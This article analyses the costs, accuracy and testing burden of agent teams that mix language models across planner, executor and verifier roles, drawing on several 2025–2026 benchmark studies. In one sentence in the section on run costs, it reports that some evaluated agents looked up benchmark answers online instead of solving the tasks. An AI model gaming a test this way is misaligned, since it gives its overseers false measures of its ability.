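Some changes take effect without a new model name. Anthropic's check on edited history applies to every account on Fable 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. A developer who tests on a new account can therefore get errors from Opus 5.5 that don't occur on an older production account. The check affects common practices, such as putting the current time in the system prompt or deleting old reminders from the history. Anthropic offers replacements for most of these, but using them requires rewriting the harness.

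Account restrictions can also limit failover. On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, only the account that produced a block of reasoning, or one linked to it, can use that block. A team that moves a job to the same model through an unlinked account on another cloud loses the earlier reasoning as well as the cache. Anthropic warns that the next response may be slower and use more tokens.

Each added provider also means another contract and more terms for storing data. The web shop's bug reports may contain customers' payment records, so the shop's lawyers would have to check three sets of terms instead of one. Storage terms can also affect the code. Under OpenAI's zero data retention, for example, the harness has to resend the full history with the encrypted reasoning because it can't rely on a conversation stored by OpenAI. Buying all the models through one cloud or gateway can reduce the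 number of bills, but the team still has to know which company processes the data.

Bills from different providers are harder to compare because each provider counts tokens its own way. OpenRouter generally counts fewer tokens than Anthropic, so a budget based on OpenRouter's counts would be too small for a team that pays Anthropic directly. Claude's compatibility layer leaves out the breakdown of token use, so a team that relies on it can't see how much of its output bill came from reasoning.

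Finding the cause of a fault takes better logs. Suppose the verifier rejects a correct patch because the test results were missing from its input. The executor may have failed to run the tests, the gateway may have dropped the message, or the harness may have cut the results to fit a smaller context. To tell these apart, the team needs the same job number on every call in a job and a copy of each message before and after translation. Cursor also keeps a separate baseline of expected errors for each tool and each model, because an error rate that is normal for one model may indicate a problem in another.

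### Work per model and work per pair

Most of this work grows with the number of models. But the work of handing over conversations grows with the number of ordered pairs of models, because passing a conversation from Claude to GPT raises different problems from passing one from GPT to Claude.

| Work | How often the team does it | Does a single-model team face it? |
|---|---|---|
| API settings, token counts and tool formats | Once per model | At each upgrade |
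| Tuning prompts and tools | Once per model | At each upgrade |
| Error baselines | Once per model | At each upgrade |
| Contract, data terms and billing | Once per provider | Once, then when terms change |
| Handover notes and history from another model | Once per pair in use, in each direction | Only if a second model sometimes takes over |
| Checking which reasoning survives a switch | Once per pair in use, in each direction | Only if a second model sometimes takes over |

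A team of models needs translation only for the handovers it uses. In the billing job, the planner passes work to the executor, the executor passes it to the verifier, and the verifier passes it back to the executor, so the team uses three of the six possible handovers. A common message format reduces the translation work to one adapter per model. Anything the format doesn't cover, such as hidden reasoning, still has to be handled separately.

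Measured costs for this work are scarce. Heule and Katz give "weeks" per model but no number of engineers or hours, and neither they nor GitHub reports what it costs to maintain support for another model, so any estimate rests on assumptions. If two engineers spend three weeks on each model at $4,000 a week each, tuning costs $24,000 per model. A three-model team has two more models to tune than a single-model team, which adds $48,000. At the earlier net gain of 50 cents a bug, the team would recover that sum after 96,000 bugs, or about 19 months at 5,000 bugs a month. If each model takes only two days, the extra cost is $6,400 and the team recovers it in under three months.

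Cursor tunes for many users and many kinds of code, so a team that repairs its own billing system can probably manage with the lower figure. The team can avoid most of the tuning by running Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex CLI, and having them exchange only the plan, the patch and the test results as files. Neither model then has to continue the other's conversation, but the team has to keep up with changes in two harnesses it doesn't control.

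## When giving roles to different models lowers the bill

Using a second model can save enough to cover the cost of tuning it if it has a lower price per token and takes over the role that uses the most tokens. In a team of a planner and an executor, that role is usually the executor, because the planner reads the task once and writes a short plan, while the executor calls tools in a loop and rereads the growing history at every turn.

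Jiang and colleagues logged the tokens used by a planner and an executor on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents. In a run that also had a verifier, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task and the executor read 239,071. The gap in dollars is smaller because output tokens cost more than input tokens. Across the five benchmarks they used, the executor cost a median of 6.3 times as much as the planner. The median ratio was 2.1 for clinical record tasks and 13.8 for olympiad mathematics.

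These ratios limit how much changing a model can save. At a ratio of 6.3, the executor accounts for 86% of the bill, so even a free planner would save only 14%. At 2.1, a free planner would save 32%.

### The billing job at November 2026 prices

Suppose the planner in the billing example reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000, including its reasoning. The executor does the same work as in the first calculation, making 20 calls that total 780,000 input tokens (58,000 of them new) and 10,000 output tokens.

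The prices are what Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) paid in their study on phone control, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* Per million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 for input and $12 for output, Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.50 and $3, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cost $0.05 and $0.25. The calculation assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price on the Gemini models and that GPT-OSS has no cache discount.

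| Planner | Executor | Cost per bug | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.444 | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.382 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | $0.159 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | $0.106 | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | $0.043 | 90% |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning costs 6.4 cents and execution 38 cents, so giving GPT-OSS the executor's role saves over five times as much as giving it the planner's. The all-Gemini team would cost 3.6 cents less if the executor could read the planner's 20,000 tokens from the cache.

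A cheap executor lowers the bill, but it saves money overall only if it fixes nearly as many bugs as the expensive one. Using GPT-OSS as executor saves 34 cents per bug attempted, or $34 per hundred. If a working patch is worth $20, that saving equals the value of 1.7 patches, so an executor that fixes two fewer bugs per hundred loses money.

GPT-OSS may also need more calls. If it takes 40 calls instead of 20, its cost roughly triples, from 4 cents to 12, because the later calls include a longer history. The mixed team would still be much cheaper than the all-Gemini team, but it would take longer.

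### Sixteen pairings on five benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark suite, AgentCARD, to find out which models suit which roles. They tested four API models from four developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1), trying every model as planner with every model as executor. Of the 16 teams, four use one model in both roles and 12 combine two different models.

All the teams used the same harness and instructions. The planner wrote a numbered list of steps, naming the tool and arguments for each, and the executor carried them out. Besides FinanceBench, the tasks came from MedAgentBench (clinical records), IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics with Python), MCP-Atlas (open-ended work with many tools) and SWE-bench Lite (bug reports from GitHub). Jiang and colleagues also tested self-hosted Qwen3.5 models (4 and 27 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS models (20 and 120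 billion), mainly as executors.

The next table summarises their accuracy results for the API models.

| Benchmark | Average of 4 single-model teams | Average of 12 mixed teams | Best single-model team | Best mixed team | Mixed teams that beat the best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 55.7% | 53.8% | 68.2% | 76.2% | 2 |
| MCP-Atlas | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 80.4% | 2 |
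| MedAgentBench | 82.1% | 82.6% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 |
| FinanceBench | 48.4% | 42.8% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 64.0% | 69.1% | 80.2% | 76.0% | 0 |

Teams that mixed models and teams that used a single model both averaged 63.2% over all five benchmarks. In both groups, each model planned as often as it executed, so the averages would differ only if combining different models had an effect of its own. Mixing models did not make these teams more accurate in general, although a few pairings did well and a developer has to find them.

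The best result on SWE-bench Lite came from a team in which GPT-5.4 planned for MiniMax. Jiang and colleagues report that this team solved 76.2% of tasks, compared with 68.2% for the all-GPT-5.4 team and 20.2% for the all-MiniMax team. For the price of the mixed team, one could send about a quarter of the tasks to the GPT-5.4 team and the rest to the MiniMax team, and solve 32.2%. The mixed team therefore gained 44 percentage points over the cost-matched line described earlier.

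Most of the 44 points reflect how badly MiniMax did alone, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison against the best result any of the four single-model teams could achieve at the same cost.

| Benchmark | Planner → executor | Gain over a mix of its own two models | Gain over the best single-model teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-5.4 → MiniMax | +44.0 | +8.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | GLM → Claude | +27.8 | +6.7 |
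| IMO-AnswerBench | Claude → GPT-5.4 | +16.7 | +9.4 |
| MedAgentBench | Claude → MiniMax | +12.4 | +2.2 |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax → GPT-5.4 | −8.1 | −20.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Claude → GLM | −36.0 | −36.2 |

On MCP-Atlas, the mixed team's 27.8-point lead is over the all-Claude team, which scored 51.3%. The all-GLM team scored 72.4%, so using GLM in both roles would have produced most of that gain.

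The paper's tables show that the gain of 44 points and the loss of 36 come from different pairs of models, although its introduction presents them as the same pair with the roles swapped. Swapping GPT-5.4 and MiniMax loses 8.1 points. The loss of 36 comes from Claude planning for GLM. That team solved 32% of tasks, while GLM solved 68% with its own plans and 72% with plans from the small GPT-OSS-20B. The paper does not explain why Claude's plans did so much harm. One possible reason is that the planner is told to leave no decisions to the executor. A planner that has not yet seen the code can name the wrong file or command, and the executor is told to follow the plan step by step.

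A cheap executor can also do much worse with one planner than with others. On MCP-Atlas, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 62.5% and 69.5% with plans from GPT-5.4, Claude or MiniMax, but 28.4% with plans from GLM.

On FinanceBench, a team with Claude planning for MiniMax scored 32.7%, below both the all-Claude team (45.3%) and the all-MiniMax team (48.7%). Jiang and colleagues describe the effect of mixing models on this benchmark as close to zero, but that is true only of the gains. No API pairing could have gained more than 4.6 points over its two models.

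The largest saving came on IMO-AnswerBench. With Claude as planner and a self-hosted Qwen3.5-27B as executor, the team scored 80.6% at $0.108 per problem, about a twelfth of the price of the all-Claude team, which scored 80.2% at $1.283. The paper gives this ratio as about a fifth in one passage, which does not match its dollar figures. The saving is large because Claude's work as executor made up at least 92% of the all-Claude bill.

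Claude's plans seem to have helped Qwen, since it scored only 65% with plans from MiniMax and 70% with plans from GLM. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 75% when it filled both roles, without any API model, and 78.1% with Claude's plans. The obvious cheaper alternative would be to use Qwen3.5-27B in both roles, but the published results don't include that setup on this benchmark.

### Testing the AgentCARD results

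As explained earlier, comparing the best of 12 mixed teams with the best of four single-model teams favours the mixed side. This advantage is larger when there are fewer tasks, and the scores suggest that some of the samples were small. Every API score on MedAgentBench is a multiple of 1/60, as expected with 60 tasks. If all 16 teams had a true success rate of 90% on 60 tasks and their results were independent, the best mixed team would beat the best single-model team by about 1.9 percentage points on average by chance. The reported gain on that benchmark is only slightly larger, at 2.2 points.

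On SWE-bench Lite, all eight scores with GLM as executor are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the test used 25 tasks. The loss of 36 points would then be a drop from 17 solved tasks to 8. Jiang and colleagues report margins of 2 to 3 points, but a score of 72% on 25 tasks has a margin of about 18 points. The gains of 6.7 to 9.4 points on three of the benchmarks may be real, but they are less certain than the published margins imply.

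To check their selection of teams, Jiang and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, picked the most accurate team on one half, and measured its accuracy on the other. They did this with five splits and reported the team they picked most often. On four benchmarks, that team also had the best overall score, and its accuracy on the held-out half was within a point of that score.

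This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The splits reuse the same tasks, so a team's average over several held-out halves tends towards its overall score, even if that score was lucky. The check also doesn't compare the chosen team with the best single-model team chosen in the same way. On the fifth benchmark, FinanceBench, the chosen team had MiniMax planning for GLM, although a team with GLM in both roles did slightly better. A stronger test would be to pick the best mixed team and the best single-model team on one half of the tasks, then compare them on the other half.

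The costs of self-hosted models assume busy GPUs. The figure of $0.108 per problem is for a server working on 1,000 tasks at once. According to Jiang and colleagues, the self-hosted part costs 1.1 times as much with ten tasks at once and 1.9 times as much with only one.

Those ratios leave out idle time. The four H100s that ran Qwen cost about $180 a day at the rate used in the study. Replacing Claude as executor saves at least $1.175 per problem before paying for the GPUs, so a team that rents them all day needs about 153 problems a day to cover the rent. With 50 problems a day, the GPUs alone would cost $3.59 per problem, nearly three times the all-Claude bill. A small team would do better to call Qwen through an API or use fewer GPUs.

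The number of GPUs also affects the price when they are busy. Qwen3.5-27B cost $0.82 per million output tokens on two GPUs, $0.46 on four and $1.72 on eight. With eight, communication between the GPUs took more time than the extra computing power saved.

These figures exclude engineering work. If tuning the second model costs $24,000, the higher estimate from the previous section, the saving on IMO-AnswerBench recovers that cost after about 20,000 problems. On MedAgentBench, using GPT-5.4 to plan for GLM cost 1.1 cents per task, about a sixth of the all-Claude price. That saves 5.5 cents per task, so recovering the $24,000 would take about 440,000 tasks. At the lower estimate of $3,200 per model, it would take about 2,700 problems on IMO-AnswerBench or 58,000 tasks on MedAgentBench.

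AgentCARD also has no single-agent runs. Even its single-model teams have a separate planner and executor, so a developer can't learn from the results whether one agent would have done the job for less.

### When the expensive role is the one that must stay strong

In the study by Favreau and colleagues, most of the cost came from a role that could not use a cheaper model. The study covers mobile-use, a system that operates Android phones, and most of the team work for its developer, Minitap. One agent plans and another tracks progress. A third, the Cortex, looks at the screen and decides what to do next, and a fourth turns its decisions into tool calls. A fifth prepares information about the device and rarely needs its model. Three other helpers also use models and run on request. One of them, which analyses screen recordings, used the same model in every test.

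To compare model choices, the researchers ran each configuration twice on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in phone apps. The strong model was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the budget model was Qwen3-VL-8B. The default configuration uses Gemini for the Cortex and a mix of small models from Meta and OpenAI for the other roles.

| Configuration | Success | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
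|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in every role | 78.9% | $1.26 | $1.60 |
| Qwen in every role except the Cortex | 79.4% | $1.12 | $1.41 |
| Default mix, with Gemini as the Cortex | 79.4% | $1.32 | $1.66 |
| Default mix, with Qwen as the Cortex | 10.0% | $0.32 | $3.20 |

Downgrading every minor role saved 11%. The executor agent uses few tokens here because it is the Cortex that repeatedly reads the screen. A developer therefore has to measure where the tokens go rather than rely on role names.

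Downgrading the Cortex as well cut the success rate to 10%. The price per task fell by three quarters, but the price per solved task doubled. The runs also took 69 hours of device time, compared with 28 for the default mix, because an agent that can't finish keeps trying.

The default mix cost 6 cents more than using Gemini throughout, even though its small models have lower list prices. Favreau and colleagues don't explain why. Caching may be part of the reason, because their executor ran on Llama 3.3 70B at $0.71 per million input tokens, which is more than Gemini would charge for cached input if the discount is 90%. A difference this small may also come from variation between runs.

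In the test of the minor roles, success rose by 0.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from −6.1 to +7.2. A loss of 6.1 points would outweigh the 14-cent saving if a completed task is worth more than $2.30. Favreau and colleagues ran this test on an early version of their system and did not repeat it on the final one, which solved 98% of the full benchmark.

On MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short tasks with simple web forms and buttons, removing agents saved more than changing their models. A single agent with the same checks and tools cost nearly 40% less than the team and did at least as well. On the longer AndroidWorld tasks, however, replacing the team with one agent lowered success by 26 points.

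Favreau and colleagues cite another phone-control study, *Jev-Mobile*, in which a cheaper executor cut API costs by 73.4% while the success rate fell from 84% to 79%. The 73.4% figure covers only successful runs, so it excludes the cost of the additional failures.

### Smaller models for search

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a team that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. A verifier decides whether the team has enough evidence. If not, a search agent looks for more. Once there is enough, an answer agent writes the reply. In the baseline, all three agents used Qwen2.5-7B. In the mixed team, the verifier still used Qwen2.5-7B, but the other two used Llama-3.2-3B, which cost a fifth as much per token.

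The mixed team was 41.8% cheaper and 31.6% faster. Since the price of the two downgraded roles fell by 80%, those roles must have used about half of the tokens. Feng and colleagues estimated the costs from market prices. They say that accuracy was nearly identical, but they show it only in a graph.

The models were trained for their roles with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct results. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model may not be as accurate in the same roles. Training can also go wrong when each agent has its own weights. With the standard training method, three separate 7-billion-parameter agents learned to avoid calling the search agent and averaged 28.0% on seven sets of questions. Feng and colleagues' method raised the average to 43.8%.

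A single 7B agent, trained with the standard method, averaged 42.1% on the same questions, within two points of the team. The study doesn't report the single agent's cost, but this option is worth pricing before mixing models.

### Choosing models under a fixed budget

*AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) used a stronger baseline than most studies. For each question, its program chooses the agents, the connections between them, and their models from a pool of 14 Qwen and DeepSeek models. The study compared this program with three existing methods for building single-model teams, running each method on each of the 14 models and keeping the best result at every budget.

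At the smallest token budget, AgentBalance scored 71.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the best single-model team scored 61.8%. At the largest budget, the scores were 88.0% and 86.8%. As the budget grew, AgentBalance's lead also shrank from 2.5 points to 0.4 on the mathematics benchmark MATH and disappeared on HumanEval. Choosing among models seems to help most when the budget is too small to use a strong model for everything.

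The choice of budgets may favour AgentBalance. On each of the three benchmarks, its four scores under token budgets are identical to its four scores under time limits, which suggests that Cai and colleagues set the budgets at points where their own system operated. MasRouter, the other system they tested that can mix models, scored below every single-model method at every token budget.

AgentBalance can also drop unneeded agents, and Cai and colleagues measured the effect of doing so separately. On MATH, matching models to roles lowered the cost by 43% compared with assigning them at random, and dropping agents lowered it by 39%. On MMLU, matching saved only 10% and dropping agents saved 44%, with almost no change in accuracy in either case. Much of the saving on MMLU therefore came from having fewer agents.

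### Which savings need a second developer

Most of these savings come from using a smaller or cheaper model, and many developers sell models in several sizes. In AgentCARD, the best team on FinanceBench used Qwen's 4B model to plan and its 27B model to execute, and scored 60.0% at 0.9 cents per question. A team with the 27B model in both roles scored 57.3%, which is too close to show that the small planner improved accuracy. On MedAgentBench, a team with Qwen3.5-27B in both roles scored 92.0%, compared with 93.3% for the best teams. An operator paying for Claude in both roles could get most of these savings by switching entirely to Qwen.

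Feng and colleagues combined Qwen with Llama but didn't compare Llama with the 3B version of Qwen2.5, which they used in other experiments, so their test can't show that using a second developer's model mattered. Favreau and colleagues also didn't compare Qwen with a smaller Gemini model in the minor roles.

The strongest evidence for combining models from different developers is the pairing of GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax as executor, which came first on both SWE-bench Lite and MCP-Atlas. When OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B replaced MiniMax, the score fell from 76.2% to 20.4% on SWE-bench Lite and from 80.4% to 63.3% on MCP-Atlas. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test smaller closed models as executors, such as Claude Sonnet working from plans by Claude Opus. MiniMax may have done well because it is a good, inexpensive executor, and an OpenAI model of similar quality might have done the same.

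In the billing job, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as executor saves 28.5 cents per bug, or $1,427 a month for 5,000 bugs. Using GPT-OSS instead of Flash saves a further 5.4 cents per bug, or $268 a month. If both executors work equally well, a team can get 84% of the possible saving without using another developer's model.

Flash also needs tuning, but it uses the same API, contract and data terms as the planner. Tuning it costs $3,200 to $24,000, which the savings from using Flash would cover in 2 to 17 months. A developer who has already tuned Flash would save only another $268 a month by switching to GPT-OSS, so it would take between one and seven and a half years to recover the cost of tuning the second model.

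## How much more testing a multi-model team needs

A developer has to test whether a cheap executor fixes nearly as many bugs as an expensive one. Each added model increases the number of teams to choose from. Telling two good teams apart also takes more tasks than most benchmarks contain.

### Counting the teams

Assigning m models to r roles gives m^r possible teams, only m of which use a single model. Four models in three roles give 64 teams, including four single-model teams. A fifth model adds 61 teams, only one of which is single-model.

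Other choices multiply these numbers. If each role has three candidate prompts, the 64 teams become 1,728 configurations, compared with 108 for the four single-model teams. A choice of two editing tools for the executor doubles both figures. If the web shop also wants a success rate for each of four types of bug, it needs 13,824 measurements for all the teams or 864 for the single-model ones, still a ratio of 16 to 1.

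Developers also have to test different levels of reasoning effort, because the highest isn't always the best. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

### Why separate scores don't reveal the best pairing

AgentCARD's results show that a model's skill at a role depends on its partner, so a developer cannot measure each model separately and combine the best scorers. On MCP-Atlas, Claude scored 35.4% as executor with plans from GPT-5.4 and 79.1% with plans from GLM. In an additional test by Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planning for Hunyuan-3-preview scored 65.8%, and the same two models with their roles swapped scored 31.1%.

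Even the results of three teams may not predict the result of a fourth. On SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax in both roles solved 20.2% of tasks. Making GPT-5.4 the planner added 56.0 points, and making it the executor instead added 27.9. GPT-5.4 in both roles solved 68.2%, whereas adding both gains to MiniMax's score would give an impossible 104.1%.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested all 81 planner-solver combinations of nine models on HotpotQA. The best team used the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, as planner and Claude Opus as solver. It scored 74.8%, compared with about 73% for Opus in both roles. DAPLab says that Opus as planner often answered the question itself, so the solver never used its search tools. With 200 questions per team, a gap of under two points could easily be chance, but finding that a much cheaper planner does as well would still be useful.

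DAPLab also asked GPT-4.1 to predict the best team. Its choices averaged 34% on HotpotQA. On a function-calling test with only one role to fill, they averaged 45%, while the best model scored 72%. So a language model's guess can be poor even when there are no interactions between roles to consider.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose two teams each succeed on about 80% of tasks, and a developer wants to detect a difference of three percentage points. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each team attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per team is about

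n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the difference. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.03, this gives about 2,800 tasks per team, or 5,600 runs. At a success rate of 50%, closer to the billing example, it gives about 4,400 per team.

The test needs fewer runs if both teams attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail say nothing about which team is better, so only the others matter. If s is the share of tasks that exactly one team solves, the number of tasks is about

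n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / d²

| Tasks that only one team solves | Tasks needed | Runs for both teams |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (results unrelated) | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 860 | 1,700 |
| 5% | 430 | 860 |

Pairing probably helps less when the teams use different models. A small prompt change on one model should leave most results the same, whereas a new model may solve some tasks the old one failed and fail some the old one solved. That variety is the reason for mixing models, but it also makes small differences in success rate harder to measure. Some disagreement comes from chance, since the same team can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

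Many agent tests use far fewer tasks than this. With 50 tasks per team and no pairing, only a difference of more than 20 points would meet the standard.

Testing many teams also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. If 60 mixed teams are all exactly as good as the best single-model team, comparing each of them with that team at the 5% level will produce an average of 1.5 false winners. A stricter threshold can prevent this, but the test then needs about 2.2 times as many tasks. It is usually cheaper to screen the teams on a small set of tasks, then run one full comparison on new tasks between the best mixed team and the best single-model team.

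### What the runs cost

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts at a task cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one full run | Highest cost of one full run | Median cost per task |
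|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (reduced set) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |

At $3.26 a task, the unpaired comparison of two teams costs about $18,000. At 44 cents a task, which is what the billing job cost on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it costs about $2,500. Running all 64 teams on 2,800 tasks each would cost about $584,000 at the higher price and about $80,000 at the lower one.

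Costs vary widely around the average. On the SWE-bench tasks, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort. The software around the model also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 series of tests by Exgentic, in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

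Testing takes staff time as well as API fees. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the leaderboard, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Someone also has to read the logs. When the researchers read theirs, they found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also discovered that one ready-made customer-service agent had been given test data, but only after they had paid for its runs, and they had to discard those results.

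### Testing fewer tasks and fewer teams

Tasks that every team solves, or that none does, cost money to run but don't show which team is better. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from item response theory, a method for designing exams. In that theory, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so a question is most informative when p is 50%.

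The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. It kept 21 of the 50 SWE-bench tasks, which saved a median of $94.50 per agent. The rank correlation with the full test was between 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The filter first needs full results from five to ten agents, and only four tasks on a scientific programming benchmark were suitable.

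The filter may rank teams well overall but fail to separate two that are three points apart, a case Ndzomga did not test separately. The break-even calculation also requires the gain in success rate on ordinary work, which a score on selected tasks doesn't measure. Ndzomga recommends a full run when a developer needs absolute scores or models have become much more capable. The filter therefore suits the screening stage better than the final comparison.

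A developer can also stop testing poor teams early. DAPLab's software, AgentOpt, first runs every team on a small batch of, say, ten tasks. It then drops any team whose plausible best score is below another team's plausible worst, doubles the batch, and repeats. Compared with running every team on every task, this saved 64% of the cost on HotpotQA and chose teams that averaged 74.1%, against 74.8% for the best team. On the function-calling test it saved only 11%, probably because the two leading models were one point apart and it could drop neither early. A more aggressive method saved 96% on HotpotQA, but the teams it chose averaged 70.0%.

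Before testing any mixed team, a developer can check whether the models fail on different tasks, using only each model's separate results.

### Finding the role that limits the team

Another way to reduce the number of teams is to find out which role most needs a better model and vary only that one. Jiang and colleagues do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. They take a weak and a strong model and test all four ways of filling the planner and executor roles. On FinanceBench, with Qwen3.5-4B as the weak model and Qwen3.5-27B as the strong one, the scores were:

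| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

A developer could upgrade the planner first or the executor first. The Shapley value averages each role's gain over both orders:

planner = ½ × (20.0 − 28.7) + ½ × (57.3 − 60.0) = −5.7

executor = ½ × (60.0 − 28.7) + ½ × (57.3 − 20.0) = +34.3

The two values add up to 28.6 points, the full gain from upgrading both roles. The executor clearly limits this team's performance. The planner's value of −5.7 is less certain because it is smaller than the likely margin of error. The scores are consistent with a test of 150 tasks, which would give a margin of about seven points if the four teams' results are independent.

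The limiting role depends on the work. With the same two models on MedAgentBench, upgrading the planner added 29.0 points and upgrading the executor added 3.0. Jiang and colleagues report that the limiting role on a benchmark stays the same when API models replace self-hosted ones. If so, a developer could identify that role with cheap models before paying for expensive ones. However, the gaps between the two roles were often small with API models. On MCP-Atlas, upgrading the planner added 1.4 points and upgrading the executor added 2.5, a difference too small to give the finding much support.

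An average over both orders can also hide a case where an upgrade lowers the score. The formula gives the executor upgrade from MiniMax to GPT-5.4 a value of about +10 points on SWE-bench Lite. But when GPT-5.4 is already the planner, the same upgrade lowers the score by 8 points. A developer should look at the four scores as well as the two values.

With three roles, the calculation requires testing eight teams. If it identifies the executor as the role to vary, the developer can fix the other two roles and try the two remaining models in that role, testing ten teams in total instead of 64. This avoids most of the testing but can miss an unusual pairing such as Ministral and Opus.

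### Searching for prompts and models together

These methods choose models while the prompts stay fixed. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so it can matter whether models or prompts are chosen first. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) presents UniMASO, a program that searches for both at once. In the main experiment, three specialist agents worked in parallel and a fourth combined their answers. Each agent could use any of five Qwen and DeepSeek models, which gave 625 possible assignments before any change of prompt.

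The search works as follows:

1. An optimizer model reads examples of one agent's work and proposes a new prompt, a new model or both.
2. UniMASO runs the changed agent and any agents that depend on it. A judge model compares the new and old results at three points: the agent's own output, its effect on the next agent, and the final answer.
3. UniMASO weighs the judge's preference against the change in cost. A version that doubles the cost must score above 57% on this preference scale, while one that halves it needs only 44%.
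4. After each round, another model reviews the whole team and adjusts the prompts and models to work together, using a record of what succeeded or failed before.

Cai and colleagues measured cost in tokens weighted by relative price. The table gives the average over five benchmarks.

| System | Average score | Cost (millions of weighted tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, optimized prompts | 69.79 | 208.28 |
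| One agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, optimized prompt | 68.25 | 30.65 |
| Four agents, prompts chosen first and models second | 66.39 | 64.15 |
| Four agents, UniMASO's joint search | 70.40 | 30.92 |

Choosing prompts first and models second produced a system that scored four points lower than the one from the joint search and cost twice as much to run. That supports searching for both together, although the comparison is based on only one run of each method.

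The 85% saving is relative to four agents on the most expensive model. A single agent on that model cost about the same as UniMASO's team and scored about two points lower. UniMASO's team beat the best single-model team by 0.61 points, a lead too small to establish on 1,585 problems. UniMASO also used some of the test questions, without their answers, during its search. This overlap probably mattered little, because scores barely changed when Cai and colleagues searched on one maths benchmark and tested on another.

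More searching did not reliably help. When UniMASO ran one extra search step per agent in each of the last two rounds, it chose a team with a slightly lower score and more than twice the running cost. Each step used only ten problems, so chance could easily decide between two similar candidates.

The search used 23.3 million input tokens and 0.37 million output tokens over the five benchmarks, which would cost about $50 at the $2 and $10 per million used in earlier examples. That came to 206 million weighted tokens, a third more than running the finished team on all 1,585 problems. Using the team instead of four agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would save that many weighted tokens after about 370 problems. Using it instead of the single agent would never make up for the search, because the team uses no fewer weighted tokens per problem.

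These figures cover the optimizer, the judge and the model that reviews the team, but not the agents' own runs during the search. With seven steps for each of four agents and ten problems per step, there must have been at least 280 such runs per benchmark, some involving only part of the team. For an agent that costs $3.26 per task, those runs could cost far more than the optimizer.

### Tracing a fault

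When a team fails, someone has to find out which part to change. Suppose the verifier accepts a patch that still charges customers twice when two timeouts overlap. The planner may have left out that case, the executor may have ignored the instruction, or the verifier may have missed the error. DAPLab points out that a test usually scores only the final result, so it can't show whether the planner gave bad instructions or the solver failed to follow good ones. DAPLab bases this argument on how agents work and did not measure how often people or programs blame the right agent.

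AgentCARD describes a case where no single agent is at fault. On MCP-Atlas, Qwen3.5-27B did badly as executor only when it was given GLM's plans, but the five other executors scored between 65.5% and 79.1% with those plans. An engineer who examined only the failed team might replace either model, and either change could appear to fix the fault.

Logs help when a message was lost or cut short. If every message arrived intact, the engineer can rerun the job, replacing one role's model at a time. Each version needs several runs because results vary by chance. Ten runs of the original team and ten with each of three replacements make 40 runs, or about $18 for the billing job at 44 cents each. If success rises from two runs in ten to eight when the planner changes, the planner's model probably matters. That doesn't prove the old plan was wrong, since the new planner may write plans that better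 suit this executor.

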